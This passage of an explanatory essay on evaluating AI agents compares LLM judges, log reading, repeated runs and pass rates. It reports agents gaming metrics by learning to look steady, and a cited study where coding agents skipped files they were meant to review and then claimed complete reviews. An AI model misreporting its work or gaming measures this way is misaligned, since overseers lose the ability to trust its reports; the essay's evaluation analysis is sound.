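Judges do worse when asked only whether an agent made a mistake. In one test by Shen and colleagues, two GPT-6 judges flagged mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. Some of those mistakes may have been real, since a later step can offset an error, as Rahman and colleagues point out. The two judges also gave identical answers in 52 of 57 cases, so a second judge from the same model family added little.

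Some important facts about a run can be found without a judge. Wang, Wen and colleagues ran a plain text search on 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the scaffold had then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. A program can also find the longest gap between completed orders without judging whether any step was wise.

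Any of these measures could become less reliable if developers train agents on them, because agents may learn to look steady. Sahoo and colleagues already suggest using their quality scores to filter training data. An agent trained to avoid long gaps might save a trivial file every 20 minutes. There doesn't seem to be an experiment on this yet, but Anthropic similarly warns that if a test checks only that an agent searches the web when it should, developers may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

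Agents also misreport their work without such an incentive. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that they had skipped files. This is another reason to rely on results that a separate program can check, and to keep some measures out of training.

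### More detail or more runs

An evaluator with a fixed budget could repeat the tasks instead of studying the logs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting only pass@1, often from a single run. An agent that solves a task half the time will get a perfect score on it in half of all single runs, and even a careful reader of one log might not notice that the agent is unreliable.

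A model's results on other attempts at a task seem to predict its success better than the log of the run itself. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two on 6,727 runs by 17 models. Predictions based only on the outcomes of the same model's other attempts had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.726 for the log alone and 0.923 for both together. There were about three attempts per task, so the outcome-based predictions used only about two results each. The log predictor relied on fairly simple features, such as message lengths, repetition and error words, so a careful reader of the log might do better. The outcomes of other attempts also can't show why an agent failed or what it damaged.

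Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading logs is cheaper than running more tests, because a judge reads a log only a few times while the agent rereads its history at every step. A rough calculation supports them. If each step adds $c$ tokens and the agent rereads everything, a run of $N$ steps processes

$$c(1+2+\dots+N)=\frac{cN(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens, while a judge that reads the finished log once processes $cN$. For a 200-step run, the ratio is about 100 to 1, so three readings would add roughly 3%. The real advantage is smaller if the agent sees only its recent history or the provider charges less for text the model has already processed. The estimate also leaves out the people who write the judge's instructions and check its labels, who may cost more than the tokens.

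Kirgis and colleagues also claim that evaluators learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs, but they don't compare the two. Their airline study supports the claim in one respect, since repeating a task with a wrong answer key only measures the wrong result more precisely. But the repeated runs helped in deciding where to look. Anthropic advises that if a leading model never solves a task in many attempts, the task is probably broken. A sensible evaluator would run each task several times and then read the logs of the strangest results.

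Once a task has a checkable measure of progress, a program can calculate basic timing data from existing logs, so collecting the data takes little money away from extra runs. Defining progress for open-ended work is much more expensive, and evaluators have less reason to pay for it while nobody knows whether breakdowns in successful runs predict later failures.

### When one number is enough

Developers can start with a pass rate to find out whether a new version has made an agent worse. Google recommends tracking it over large batches of tests, because single runs are noisy. Anthropic keeps sets of tasks that its agents should pass nearly every time, so a fall in the score suggests that something has broken. Developers need the logs only afterwards, to find out what broke.

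Success rates are also enough for deciding which tasks to give an agent when computing is limited. In simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues using recorded runs, choosing tasks by their expected success rate and computing use solved up to 3.5 times as many tasks as trying them in turn. Adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs didn't improve the result.

An aggregate score is also enough for short, cheap jobs whose results someone checks and whose side effects are easy to undo. If the shop owner has an agent repair the sales script on a copy of the files and tests the result before using it, a poor run wastes only a few minutes and a little money. The owner can then decide whether to use the agent again from its pass rate and average cost.
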